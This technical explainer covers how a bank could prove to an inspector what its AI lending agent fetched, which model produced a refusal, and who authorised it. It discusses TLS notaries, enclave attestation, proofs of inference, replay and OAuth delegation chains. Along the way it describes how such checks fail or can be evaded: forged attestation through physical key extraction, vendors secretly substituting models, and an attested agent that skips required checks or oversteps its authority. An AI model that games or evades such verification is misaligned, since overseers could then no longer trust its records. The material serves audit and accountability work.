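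The proof convinces only the notary, since the notary and the bank together held the whole key and could have invented the session. For an inspector who arrives later, the notary has to sign a statement that it took part in a real session with the bureau's server. According to TLSNotary, nobody can add a witness after the session ends, so the bank must decide to use a notary before it makes the call, when it doesn't yet know which loans an inspector will ask about.

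The strength of the evidence also depends on who runs the notary. If the bank runs its own, the evidence is no stronger than the bank's ordinary log. The bank could use an independent company, or it could use several notaries and accept a figure only when enough of them agree, though using several seems to require repeating the query with each one. If a regulator ran the notary, it would not have to trust anyone else, but its notary would have to be online for every call that any bank wanted to prove.

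#### The proxy variant

Two-party computation is slow because the parties exchange so much data. In the proxy variant, the notary relays the encrypted traffic between the bank and the bureau and keeps a copy, but can't read it. Afterwards, the bank proves that it held the session's keys and that the relayed traffic decrypts to the reply it claims. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes facts about secret data without revealing the data.

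Proxy mode requires the extra assumption that no attacker controls the network between the notary and the bureau. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) warns that such an attacker could redirect the connection to a fake server. The notary also learns which server the bank is contacting, which it need not learn during the connection in the joint version. The bureau may also refuse the request because it comes from the notary's address. Many web services block requests from data centres, and a credit bureau that accepts connections only from its clients' known addresses would refuse the notary too.

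*Proxying Is Enough* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the proxy design protects the integrity of ordinary web traffic only because web messages contain padding of variable length. Without that padding, integrity is not guaranteed in general. When the reply is fixed in advance, integrity depends on the cipher. ChaCha20-Poly1305 meets the paper's condition, but AES-GCM, another common cipher, does not.

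#### Time and bandwidth

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for a request of 1 KB and a reply of 2 KB:

| Connection | Joint computation | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

Most of the difference comes from about 30 MB that the client has to upload before the handshake starts. This takes around 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second and about one second at 1 gigabit per second, where the proxy is only 1.8 times faster. A bank's servers are at the fast end of that range, so a bank has little reason to accept the weaker version for speed.

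Larger messages require more upload. In its 2025 documentation, TLSNotary estimated 39 MB of upload for a 1 KB request with a 100 KB reply, a plausible reply size for a credit report. Forty such calls would need about 1.6 GB. Each extra kilobyte sent adds roughly 10 MB of upload, while each extra kilobyte received adds about 40 KB. This suits a credit check, which sends a short request and gets a long reply.

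Notarisation suits calls to the AI model less well, because an agent resends the whole conversation at each turn, so each call has more data to notarise. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, notarised an agent's calls to several commercial models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds, the first notarised call took 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6. These delays would matter in a live chat with customers, but hardly at all to a bank that used to wait 15 hours for a mortgage file.

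The software is also less mature than the theory. TLSNotary supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3, so if the bureau stopped accepting the older version, the bank could no longer notarise its replies this way. PSE's *TLSNotary* roadmap listed the work on TLS 1.3 as paused in 2026. TLSNotary has since announced its first beta release. Records that must last for decades are also at risk because a large quantum computer would break both the handshake and the channel to the notary. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, advises planning to notarise long-lived data again. This risk is much smaller for a loan refusal that the bank must keep for 25 months than for a patient's record.

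### Hardware that fetches the data

The bank can also send the request from an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. The program inside connects to the bureau, reads the reply and signs it. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware adds its own signed statement of which program is running.

Enclaves are fast. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DECO's most complex application took about 14 seconds, mostly for a zero-knowledge proof, while a comparable application on Town Crier, an earlier enclave system, took about 0.6 seconds. Grigor and colleagues found that passing an agent's calls through an enclave usually made them take 1% to 20% longer. Their trading agent used the enclave for public market prices and a notary for its model calls, which carried secret keys. Turnkey, a company that runs software in enclaves,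 has built a similar fetcher. Brousseau's *TLS sessions from within TEEs* presents it as a way to make web responses hard to disown.

Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, has to check that customers' payments went through. It recently replaced the proxy notary it used for this with an enclave at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and reports that the time per check fell from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary, which develops the rival approach and acknowledges that it is not neutral, examines the change in *Where does your trust live?* (2026). It agrees that forgery became harder. Peer alone had held the old signing key, so one compromised operator could have vouched for a payment that never happened, whereas a forger now has to defeat AWS. But it objects on privacy grounds that the customer's login and the full reply now appear unencrypted inside hardware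 that someone else owns.

That objection is weaker for the lending agent because the login belongs to the bank, which reads the whole credit report anyway. The inspector cares mainly about forgery, and TLSNotary concedes that the enclave helps against it.

The inspector would still have to find out what the program in the enclave does, because a program that fetched the bureau's reply and then added $300 to the debts would also produce valid attestations. The attestation contains a hash of the program, so someone has to read the source code, build the program from it, and check that the result has the same hash. Peer had promised to publish its code but had not done so when TLSNotary wrote in June 2026.

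Physical access is the other weak point. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes TEE.fail, an attack that takes about $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes of physical access to the machine. The attack is hard to carry out in someone else's guarded data centre, but if the enclave is in the bank's own building, the guards work for the firm under inspection. Attestation from an enclave in an outside company's data centre would therefore be better evidence.

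The bank can combine the two methods by running the notary's software inside an enclave. A dishonest notary would then have to break the hardware as well, and the notary still wouldn't see the data. Grigor and colleagues measured 152 seconds for 32 turns with this arrangement and 136 seconds with an ordinary notary. The added protection seems worth 12% more time.

### The payslip and its history

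The customer uploaded the payslip to the bank, so a record of that connection would prove only that the customer sent it. Evidence of the payslip's origin has to be in the file. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A program that creates a file attaches a manifest containing a hash of the content and statements about how the program made it, and signs it all under a certificate. A program that later edits the file can add a second manifest that refers to the first.

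If the employer's payroll software attached a manifest and a customer changed $3,900 to $5,200 in the file, the file would no longer match the hash in the manifest. The customer could avoid this by deleting the manifest or photographing a printout of the payslip. As long as many honest customers send payslips without a manifest, the bank can't treat a missing one as a sign of fraud. A forger could also make a new payslip and sign it with a different certificate, so the agent has to check both that the signature is valid and that the signer is a payroll company or employer it recognises.

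Signing devices have failed in practice. In 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. A photographer then found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could include a picture from elsewhere and sign the result as its own. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of honest photographers. Normally a trusted timestamp lets a checker accept signatures made before a revocation, but this flaw had existed before anyone discovered it, so an early timestamp proved little. Payroll software could fail in the same way if it let an employer type any figure into a payslip just before the software signed it.

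Unlike the Nikon flaw, earlier attacks on camera authentication relied on stolen keys. In 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft extracted the keys that Canon cameras used to authenticate photographs and published fakes that passed Canon's own check. It did the same with Nikon's earlier system in 2011.

The program that checks the signature can also be wrong. Payslips are usually PDFs, which have their own form of digital signature. In 2019, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum altered signed PDFs and got 21 of 22 desktop viewers to report the signatures as valid. An agent that relies on a similar checker would record the error in the bank's file, where it would look like strong evidence.

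### How much of a run the signatures cover

The lending agent makes only two calls to outside services. An agent that assembles a mortgage file might make 40, to employers, banks, tax offices, insurers and valuers. If each response independently has the same chance *p* of carrying a signature, the chance that all *n* responses carry one is *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each response is signed | Chance that all 40 are |
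|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

If each response has a 95% chance of being signed, the average run has two unsigned responses, and about one run in eight has none. For half of all runs to have every response signed, that chance would have to be 98.3%.

A service usually signs all of its responses or none, so real calls aren't independent. If the 40 calls went to four companies, each with a 95% chance of having adopted signing, there would be an 81% chance that every response in the run was signed. Firms that used only companies that sign would have nearly perfect records, while others would have a gap in every file.

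Which responses lack signatures matters more than how many do. A missing signature on a postcode lookup is harmless. But if the agent accepts either a signed payroll response or an unsigned payslip as proof of income, a dishonest applicant will send the payslip. Similarly, a bank that wanted to falsify its file would alter the unsigned responses. The bank could notarise calls to sources that don't sign, and send a case to a human when a decisive figure (in the lending example, income or existing debts) has no proof of origin.

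### When the signed answer is wrong

Blockchain developers call the remaining difficulty the oracle problem. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can, for example, pay out when a share price passes a certain level. It can't look up the price itself, because every computer in the network has to run it and get the same result, and a website might give different answers at different moments. It relies on an outside service, called an oracle, to supply the figure. The blockchain then preserves whatever the oracle supplied, true or false. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites losses of more than $400 million in 41 attacks that exploited this weakness during 2022.

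The lending agent is in much the same position as the smart contract, and a signed reply can be unreliable in several ways. For example, the source may be mistaken, as Equifax was about its credit scores.

The reply may also be out of date. Suppose the $1,400 of debt payments includes $500 for a car loan the customer paid off last week, but the bureau updates its files only once a month. The bureau's signature is valid and its reply matches its records. But without the car loan, the customer's payments would total $1,350, or 35% of the income the payroll service reported, and the bank should have approved the application.

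A bank could also present an old reply as if it were new. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent this, and that an operator can choose which proofs to show. A signed timestamp helps, and so does a random number that the agent puts in each request and the source includes in its signed reply. Neither would have caught the car loan, because the bureau did answer that day. To catch it, the bureau would have to include the date it last heard from each lender.

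The source may also be dishonest. Comparing it with a second source helps only if the two are independent. If the payroll service gets its figures from the employer, a payslip and a payroll response that agree may both repeat the same false figures. Even an honest source can pass on text that someone else wrote, including hidden instructions to the agent.

Accountants have faced a similar confusion about blockchains. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024) quotes researchers who warn auditors not to rely on information in a blockchain without testing it. It also cites one who thinks fraud is nearly impossible, because an accountant would have to send the false data to every computer in the network and get them all to accept it. The warning fits the credit report better, because agreement across the network on what the bureau reported doesn't show that the customer still owes the money.

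A signature can show who made the error. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025) lists accountability as a separate requirement from authenticity, meaning that a source should have something to lose if its data is false. If the bureau signed the reply that included the car loan, it can't later claim that the bank misread or altered its data. The customer then knows to dispute the debt with the bureau, and the inspector can examine what the bank's agent did with the figure.

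## Proving which model and software produced an output

Even if the credit bureau and the payroll service sign their figures, the inspector has only the bank's word for how the agent got from those figures to a refusal. The bank's file records that version X of a model refused the loan under instructions the bank had approved. But the bank might have run a cheaper model that week, or used an old draft of the instructions, which told the agent to refuse anyone whose income figures disagreed.

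The bank may not know what ran if it rents the model from an AI company (the vendor) and reaches it only over the internet, because the vendor can change the model behind the interface. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a vendor could save money without customers noticing: switching to a smaller model at busy times, rounding the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) more coarsely than advertised, dropping the early part of a long conversation, or reusing its answer to a similar request. In the lending case, the dropped part might contain the payslip.

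The inspector could check the bank's claim through attested hardware, through a mathematical proof of the computation, or by running the model again.

### Attested hardware

An enclave can run the agent just as it can fetch a credit report, and remote attestation then gives evidence of which software was inside. The usual vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a document of the internet's standards body. Applied to the lending agent, the process has four steps:

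1. Each layer of software measures the next, which means hashing it before starting it. A small program fixed in the machine measures the program that loads the operating system, which measures the operating system, which measures the agent's harness and its settings.
2. The hardware signs the hashes. The signed list is the evidence, and the machine is the attester.
3. A verifier compares the hashes with reference values, such as the hash of the harness that the bank approved. It also needs an endorsement, usually from the chip's maker, that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
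4. The verifier issues an attestation result, and the relying party (here the inspector) decides whether to accept it.

RFC 9334 allows one organisation to play several of these roles. If the bank runs the verifier and also supplies the reference values, the result is little stronger evidence than the bank's own statement. The bank should therefore keep the raw evidence so the inspector can have someone else appraise it.

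The evidence describes a machine, so the inspector still needs to link that evidence to this refusal. The program in the enclave can create a key pair, put the public key in the evidence, and sign each output with the secret key. A valid signature on the refusal shows that a program with the listed hashes produced it.

Large models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a protected Nvidia GPU needs a protected CPU beside it, and the two encrypt everything they exchange. In the H100 generation, the GPU's memory is unencrypted and the direct links between GPUs are unprotected. A model that runs on several H100s therefore has to send data between them through the CPU. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt both the memory and the links.

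Confidential computing reduces speed only slightly if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without it on one machine and measured a 1% to 3% loss of speed. With common software's standard settings, the loss was 30% to 40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but a bank could repeat the comparison on its own machines. Older chips have other slowdowns. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which protected machines took longer to swap one model for another, which would affect a bank that keeps several models on one GPU.

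#### What a measurement covers

A measurement covers the agent's code and settings but not what it does afterwards. If the machine hashes the weights and the standing instructions along with the harness, the evidence can support the bank's claim about which weights and instructions were loaded. But an approved agent that skipped the payroll check, or refused a loan that only a human was allowed to decide, would produce the same valid evidence as one that followed the rules. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) adds that an attested agent can still pick up a new tool while it runs.

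The bank can narrow this gap by putting rules in the harness, such as one that blocks any refusal until the payroll response has arrived. The measurement then includes the rule, so the evidence shows that it was in force.

#### When the operator owns the machine

Attestation works only while the chip's signing key stays secret. In 2025, several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could get around the memory encryption on Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail, the $1,000 attack described earlier, also recovered signing keys. An attacker with such a key can sign evidence that a program ran in an enclave when it didn't. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to resist physical attacks, and Nvidia said physical security can reduce the risk.

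That answer is reasonable for a company that rents a guarded server and worries about other tenants, but it doesn't help an inspector when the operator owns the machine. A bank would need to compromise only one machine to forge evidence about many loans. A vendor's attestation of its own servers has the same weakness, so it protects customers against an intruder or a rogue employee more than against the vendor's management.

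### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a particular model produced a reply, without relying on trusted hardware. Inference means running a trained model to get an output. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. For each reply, the vendor then produces a proof that those weights give that reply to the prompt. Anyone can check the proof years later without having the weights.

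Checking takes much less computation than recomputing because random tests expose false answers. Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the vendor claims that *AB* = *C*, where each matrix is *n* by *n*. Multiplying *A* by *B* takes about *n*³ multiplications. The inspector could instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications. If the claim is false, almost every choice of *r* exposes it. For *n* = 4,096, the test takes 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Proofs of inference use related tests for every step of the model, and apply them to commitments so that the checker doesn't need the matrices.

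These tests need exact whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round after most steps. The usual solution is a whole-number version of the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The proof covers every rounding step, the choice of each word, and the decision to stop. The system's arithmetic wraps around to zero like a clock, at a fixed number of about 2.1 billion, so it also has to keep every sum below that number. Otherwise a vendor could pass off a sum that was wrong by exactly that number.

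#### Size and speed

Proofs have become much faster in the past year. *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical for production, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply (a token is a word or part of one) from a model with 13 billion weights. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model, and the estimate multiplied that time by 2,000. Newer systems prove a whole sequence together.

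The largest model whose outputs have been proved so far is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The system that proved them is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and presented in November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one earlier system had proved this model's outputs, and that it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

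The table also includes two slower results, from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The hardware and guarantees differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 | 526 seconds on an ordinary processor | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
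| Llama 2 | 7 billion | One pass | 388 seconds with zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | Solberg |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds on one GPU | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds on one GPU, in batches | Pogorelec |

Proving an output still takes far more computing time than generating it. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as inference, but each 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents. The lending agent's run produces seven outputs (six tool calls and a closing summary). If each needed a 4,096-token proof, the bank would pay about 45 cents and wait 11 minutes, which is little for a decision on a $20,000 loan.

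#### What the proofs leave out

According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. A 200-token refusal letter would need either many proofs or an optional setting that checks every token by a looser standard. FlashProve also can't detect whether someone cut a reply short. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, but they would gradually reveal private weights over about 20,000 proofs, so they suit a bank that runs an open-weight model itself. FlashProve is a better fit for a vendor that keeps its weights private.

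The whole-number version also sometimes chooses a different next token from the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 did so at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's version of its model did so at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. If the bank used the original model to refuse the loan, it might be unable to prove an honest refusal afterwards. To avoid this, it would have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions and accept some loss of accuracy.

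Song's system avoids this by letting the vendor run its normal software. It records the intermediate results and proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, a vendor could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch large substitutions, such as a cheaper model, and lists small changes to the output as outside the guarantee, so the system may not catch a vendor changing "approved" to "refused". Lowering the limit on replaced tokens from 50% to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 6.6. Song has tested the system mainly on small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

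*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that takes even less computation. The vendor commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the model. The client can check the revealed values in about 12 milliseconds, but they cover only a small part of the computation.

None of these proofs shows that the bank acted on the run it proved. If the model picks its words partly at random, the bank could rerun it until it got a refusal and prove only that run. Solberg's system ties the random choices to a number that the client supplies, which stops a vendor from doing this. If the bank is the client, someone else should supply the number. A proof also doesn't check whether the information in the prompt is true, so it would pass even if the model refused a loan because of a forged payroll figure.

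### Running the model again

In a replay, the inspector gives version X the recorded inputs and compares its answer with the refusal on file. This needs no special chips or proofs, but even an honest bank may not be able to reproduce its own refusal word for word.

Rerunning a request may not reproduce its output, partly because the order of additions affects floating-point results. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server batches requests from many customers, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The same request can therefore give slightly different scores to the possible next tokens, depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may change too. The vendor may also have updated the software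 or the model without changing the model's name.

Deterministic inference fixes the order of additions so that identical inputs give identical outputs. The AI company Thinking Machines puts the overhead at 5%, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, calls its own minimal. Both use it when training models, and the overhead might be higher in a busy public service. Zhou cites the EigenAI system, which reproduced every output exactly with a negligible loss of speed, but only on a fixed type of GPU, so the inspector would need the same type.

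Without determinism, the inspector has to decide how much difference to tolerate. According to Zhou, *DiFR* found that more than 98% of tokens matched on a second run. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, a 200-token letter would come out identical less than 2% of the time.

#### Zhou's design for agents

Zhou's design combines replay with certificates and a log. Each agent has a certificate that names its model and version and includes a hash of its list of tools, so adding a tool invalidates the certificate. The certificate also specifies whether an auditor should expect replay to give an exact match, a partial match or no match. The log stores hashes of what the agents and people in a process send each other, with signatures from both sender and receiver. The checks other than replay add about 0.6 milliseconds to a tool call that usually takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.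 Replay requires another run of the model.

To test how well replay works, Zhou gave 100 prompts, ten times each, to nine models from seven vendors, all set to choose their highest-scoring token. On average, two answers from the same model matched at 53.8% of character positions, and answers from different models matched at 11.4%.

| Model | Average match with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
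| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

All of these scores except Claude Haiku 4.5's are far below the 98% in *DiFR*, probably because *DiFR* checks each token against the recorded tokens before it, while Zhou's models wrote each answer from the beginning. One extra word near the start also lowers the character score sharply, because it moves every later character out of place. The models are older than the best ones of late 2026, but the range of scores shows that a bank's choice of model affects how well anyone can check the model's outputs.

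Zhou's best cut-off for telling a genuine model from a substitute was a score of 0.146. At that cut-off, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to 43 percentage points, so a single replay is weak evidence of which model produced a particular refusal.

Repeated tests give a better answer to a different question, namely how often the substitute behaves unlike the approved model. If it fails the comparison on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. When all *n* tests pass, the auditor can rule out any *p* for which that chance is below a chosen level *α*. This leaves

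*p* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

With *α* = 1%, ten passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 37%, 50 passes with up to about 9%, and 200 with up to 2.3%. Zhou also planted hidden behaviours in three small models, and replay with ten prompts detected the altered models 99% of the time on average.

The formula assumes that the genuine model reliably passes, but a genuine model that passed each test 95% of the time would pass 50 in a row only 8% of the time. An inspector also cannot tell from a failure rate of at most 2.3% whether this customer's refusal was one of the failures.

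Zhou also assumes that people and organisations are honest and that only agents misbehave. The signed log stops a compromised agent from inventing its inputs, because the sender has signed them. But the bank sends the agent its instructions, and in the basic design the firm that deploys the agents also keeps the log. A dishonest bank could sign false instructions later. To rule this out, an inspector would need the bank to have submitted the hashes to an outside transparency service when it sent the instructions.

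When agents pass work to each other, one unverifiable agent weakens the evidence for every agent after it. Suppose one agent reads a loan applicant's payslip and another decides on the loan. If nobody can check the first agent, a perfect replay of the second shows only that it correctly used whatever figure it received.

Zhou also offers a private form of replay. The bank, or a service that reruns the model for it, proves that the old and new answers match closely enough without revealing either answer. A proof for about 1,000 characters takes 174 milliseconds. The auditor still has to trust whoever reran the model, and only one chosen auditor can rely on the proof, so an inspector couldn't give it to a court as evidence.

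Zhou gives a proof time of about 120 seconds per interaction for another system, BAID, but this shouldn't be compared directly with the times for Solberg's system or FlashProve. Zhou describes the proof as covering the entire computation of a model with 7 billion weights, whereas *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the paper that introduced BAID, describes a proof that covers only the agent's own program and the secure connection over which a remote model's answer arrived. That proof would show that the answer came from the vendor's server, but not which model the vendor ran.

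#### Testing a vendor's model from outside

A customer can also test whether a vendor's service behaves like the model it claims to offer. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions about numerical facts at the limit of what the genuine model can answer correctly, because a different model will tend to get a different set right. The method detected all 155 substitutions in the main experiment and raised no false alarms. Of 28 services tested that resell access to models, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised.

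*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely the claimed model would have been to write a service's replies. The test accepted all 26 honest services and detected one that used a different model for 10% of requests. It took a few hundred requests and cost cents in fees. Tests like these could catch a vendor that saves money by serving a cheaper model to thousands of customers. They can't identify which model produced a single past refusal, and a vendor that recognised the test could send its requests to the genuine model.

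### Choosing between them

| | Attestation | Proof of inference | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector trusts | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | The mathematics and the checking program | The recorded inputs and whoever runs the model again |
| Cost | 1% to 3% of speed if well configured | Roughly 40 to 95 times the cost of inference | One more run for each check |
| What a vendor must do | Use protected chips and hand over the evidence | Commit to its weights and produce proofs | Keep the version available, preferably with deterministic inference |
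| Evidence about one refusal | Strong if nobody has tampered with the machine | Strong if the proof covers every token | Strong only with deterministic inference |

A bank that runs an open-weight model itself can use all three methods. With Solberg's, it can save the inputs and produce the proof only when an inspector asks, because the whole-number model always gives the same output for the same inputs. Before making the decision, it would still have to publish the commitment to the weights and place a fixed record of the inputs somewhere outside its control. Attestation can then cover every run with little overhead, preferably on machines in someone else's building.

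When the bank uses a model through a vendor's interface, it controls only the harness. It can attest the harness and have a notary witness the connection, which would show that the vendor's server sent the refusal and the model name. The inspector would have to trust the vendor that the name was correct. That may be enough for a loan decision, since the vendor has no stake in who gets a loan, and occasional outside tests can limit the risk that the vendor substitutes a cheaper model.

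Stronger evidence requires the vendor's help. Song notes that the usual GPU attestation doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so some vendors couldn't offer it on all their machines. To replay an output, an outsider needs the weights, the full prompt and any random seed, and a vendor with a private model won't release its weights. An inspector can check a FlashProve proof without any of these, but FlashProve is a prototype. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's team has machine-checked the protocol but doesn't promise that the paper, the checked version and the running code all match.

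### When the vendor has retired the model

Suppose the vendor withdraws version X in the fourth month and the inspector arrives in the sixth. The inspector can no longer send version X the recorded inputs or test the service from outside. Running its successor wouldn't show whether version X refused the loan, because a newer model might approve the loan even if version X had refused it.

The inspector can still use evidence saved at the time of the decision. A saved proof can be checked against the vendor's published commitment without the model. Seven FlashProve proofs take up about 130 MB, so a bank that saved seven for each of 100,000 loan decisions a year would store about 13 terabytes a year. The inspector can also check saved attestation evidence if the bank kept the reference values and the chip maker's certificates. But if researchers have broken that type of chip since the decision,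 the inspector has to consider whether the bank could have broken it first, as with the flaw in Nikon's camera.

If the bank saved neither, only the vendor can help. Vendors may keep old weights after they close a service. Anthropic, for example, said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An exact replay also needs the old software, the original settings and the same type of GPU. The bank's contract could require the vendor to keep all of these for the 25 months that Regulation B covers, and to run version X again at a regulator's request. Without such a contract, the inspector could ask whether the vendor still has its own record of the call, which might show the version it used.

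## Tying an action to an agent and to the person who authorised it

The bank's loan system has its own entry for the refusal: "Refused, 10:04, M. Ortiz". Ortiz, a loan officer, was at lunch at 10:04. The lending agent had logged in with Ortiz's account, so the system recorded Ortiz as the actor instead of the agent.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In 43% of organisations, agents used shared service accounts, and in 31% they worked under a person's identity. 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in finding a problem. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 36% gave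 agents a dedicated identity and 12% were unsure what their agents used. Many organisations used several of these arrangements.

Borrowed accounts also give agents too much power. An agent with Ortiz's login can do anything Ortiz can, including approving a large mortgage. In the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, 74% of respondents said agents often get more access than they need, and only 18% based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions.

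*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Suppose Ortiz authorises an agent to use a loan system. If the agent impersonates Ortiz, the two are indistinguishable to the loan system. An auditor needs delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and is identified to the loan system as acting for Ortiz.

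### Building a delegation chain

A delegation chain is the sequence of grants by which authority passes from a person to an agent and then to other programs. Suppose Ortiz assigns the loan application to the lending agent. The agent refuses the loan and asks a letter-sending service to write to the customer. The service looks up the address in the bank's customer database.

The bank first gives each running copy of the agent its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe how SPIRE, an open-source program, does this. When a program requests an identity, SPIRE checks details such as the program's user account and the hash of its software package against a registered list. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get the lending agent's identity just by requesting it. If the bank runs 200 copies of the agent, the inspector can find out which one refused the loan. The payments company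 Block already uses a system of this kind.

The agent then needs a credential to show to other systems. Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it. To prevent this, the agent generates a key pair, keeps the secret key, and gets a credential tied to the public key. It uses the secret key to sign details of each request, such as the address and time, so a thief who has only the credential can't use it. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want credentials to be short-lived, which limits the damage if a thief steals the key too.

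Next, the agent gets permission to act for Ortiz. It sends two tokens, one identifying Ortiz and one identifying itself, to the bank's authorisation server, which issues access tokens. Ortiz's token can include a field called "may_act" that names who is allowed to act for Ortiz. If the server accepts the request, it issues a new token in which "sub" (subject) names Ortiz and "act" (actor) names the agent.

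The letter service makes a similar exchange before it calls the customer database. The main fields of its token would look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "address.read",
  "sub": "ortiz",
  "act": {
    "sub": "letter-service",
    "act": { "sub": "lending-agent-42" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" names the program that is acting now, and the inner one names the program before it. The "scope" field lists what the holder may do, and each grant in the chain should narrow it:

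| Who is acting | Permissions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz | Decide loans up to $50,000, send letters, read addresses | 8 hours |
| Lending agent, for Ortiz | Decide this application, send one letter, read this customer's address | 10 minutes |
| Letter service, for Ortiz | Read this customer's address | 1 minute |

An attacker who took over the letter service could read one address for a minute but couldn't change the loan decision.

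The short lifetimes matter because the exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the bank suspends Ortiz at noon, a token the agent obtained at 11:59 stays valid until it expires, unless the bank has built a way to cancel it.

### Where the chain breaks

One exchange works well, but longer chains are less reliable. The IETF's specification requires a system that receives a token to decide access using only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. The customer database would therefore give the letter service access even if the inner field named an agent that the bank had never approved.

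The specification also has no rules for how successive servers should preserve and check the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the chain a token discloses. Krishnan works at JPMorgan Chase, so at least one large bank has taken an interest. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe the actors, which Kühlewind and Birkholz would use to mark whether an actor is an AI agent or a human-operated program. The actor-chain and actor-profile proposals are both drafts, and Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a long chain verify the chain back to the person.

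Even with such a standard, a server would have trouble checking that each grant is narrower than the last. If the bank's permission is "read income" and the payroll company's is "payroll history", a program can't determine which is broader unless the two companies have agreed on definitions.

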